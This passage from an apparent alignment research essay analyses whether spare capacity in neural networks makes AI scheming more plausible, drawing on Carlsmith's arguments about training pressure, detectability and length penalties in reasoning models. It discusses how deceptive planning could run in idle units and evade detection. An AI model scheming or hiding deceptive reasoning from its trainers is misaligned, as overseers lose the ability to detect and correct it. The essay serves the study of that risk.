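One could argue that the extra parts are useful because redundancy can make a network more robust. Suppose each unit's output carries independent noise with variance v. A single unit with outgoing weight 7 passes on noise with variance 49v. Two identical units with outgoing weights of 3.5 produce the same signal with noise variance 2 × 3.5² × v = 24.5v, half as much, so a developer who trains with noise would have good reason to keep both.

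This affects near-minimality only through how we define the task. If performance includes robustness to noise, the network with one unit no longer performs as well as the larger one, and the slack ratio falls. The ratio also falls if performance includes the rare facts and long tasks on which compressed models do worse than their averages suggest. But if the smaller network does everything the task requires, the larger one is larger than necessary, whatever the reason.

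Some redundancy helps only during training. Extra units can help a network escape poor solutions, and models pruned during training seem to benefit from the weights they had earlier. Such weights were useful, so they were not a mistake by the training method. But they are no longer needed once training is over, and plain gradient descent has no step that removes them. This matters for arguments about scheming, which depend on training to remove machinery that has stopped being useful or never was.

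### What follows for scheming

A dense network performs the same multiplications for every token, whether or not a given weight contributes anything. A network that leaves part of its capacity idle takes as long to run as one that uses that part to plan a deception, so unused size creates no pressure towards speed. The same is mostly true of a mixture of experts that uses a fixed number of experts per token.

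Extra reasoning can still hurt performance if it competes with useful work. In Carlsmith's example, the model decides to play along before it starts the task, so it loses ten steps. If that reasoning can run alongside the task in units that would otherwise be idle, it may have almost no effect on performance. Carlsmith raises this possibility, and slack makes it more plausible, although idle units scattered across a network may be hard to use together.

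The effect of using up 0.1% of the network would also be hard to detect. At the rate implied by the two Llama-2 models compared earlier, making the network 0.1% smaller would raise the loss by roughly 0.0002, 500 times less than the strict tolerance of 0.1. Compression experiments are much too coarse to show whether training responds to differences this small.

Gradient descent follows slopes, so a small but consistent performance advantage can add up over many steps. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every honest one, and that each training step can at least halve the set of candidates. A hundred steps would then cancel out the schemers' advantage in numbers, and a training run may have a million. He made up the figure of 2¹⁰⁰, but as with the idle gates, the outcome depends on the number of alternatives and the strength of selection. Without a penalty, training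 doesn't select against idle gates, but it may select against scheming if scheming reduces performance.

Models that reason in text before answering don't use a fixed amount of computation, because extra reasoning makes their output longer. Developers can penalize length, which creates direct pressure towards speed. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* doubts that this pressure matters much for a model like DeepSeek's R1-Zero. It predicts, with 75% confidence, that if such a model began with a short passage of scheming in its reasoning, a comparable amount of training with a mild length penalty would not remove it. Nobody has reported running the experiment. The essay attributes the lack of scheming in ordinary training mainly to the human text that models learn from first, which makes their reasoning resemble that of people trying to solve a problem.

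Unused capacity also weakens one of the arguments that scheming will arise. Carlsmith finds pressure towards simplicity most plausible when a simpler goal frees parameters that can improve performance elsewhere. Freeing parameters helps little if the network already has capacity to spare, but it helps more if the network is full, as may be true of language models trained on far more text than they can memorize. Carlsmith suggests that freeing parameters could matter most early in training, when less of the network does anything useful.

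A network with room for a schemer won't necessarily contain one. Ten idle gates wired at random into a circuit of 1,000 would match one particular ten-gate design less than once in 10⁵⁰ tries. Many designs might work, but an organized plan needs far more than ten gates, so idle gates are very unlikely to form one by chance, and training would have to build it.

A schemer's planning is also useful during training, because it leads the model to behave well. Deleting it would hurt performance unless something else produced the same behavior, such as the fixed answer "yes" in Christiano's example. Carlsmith notes that training might make this replacement by storing the conclusion "do well in training" and then discarding the goal that led to it. Whether it would do so depends on whether a series of small weight changes leads there without any of them raising the loss.

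The same condition applies to how a schemer could arise. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is curious about things within a single training task. Making it care about a slightly longer period may not lead it to scheme, and without scheming the change brings no gain for gradient descent to follow. But he is wary of relying on this, because intuitions about what small steps can reach have been wrong before, as with the claim that eyes could not have evolved. We cannot tell from the finished network's size which paths of small improvements exist.
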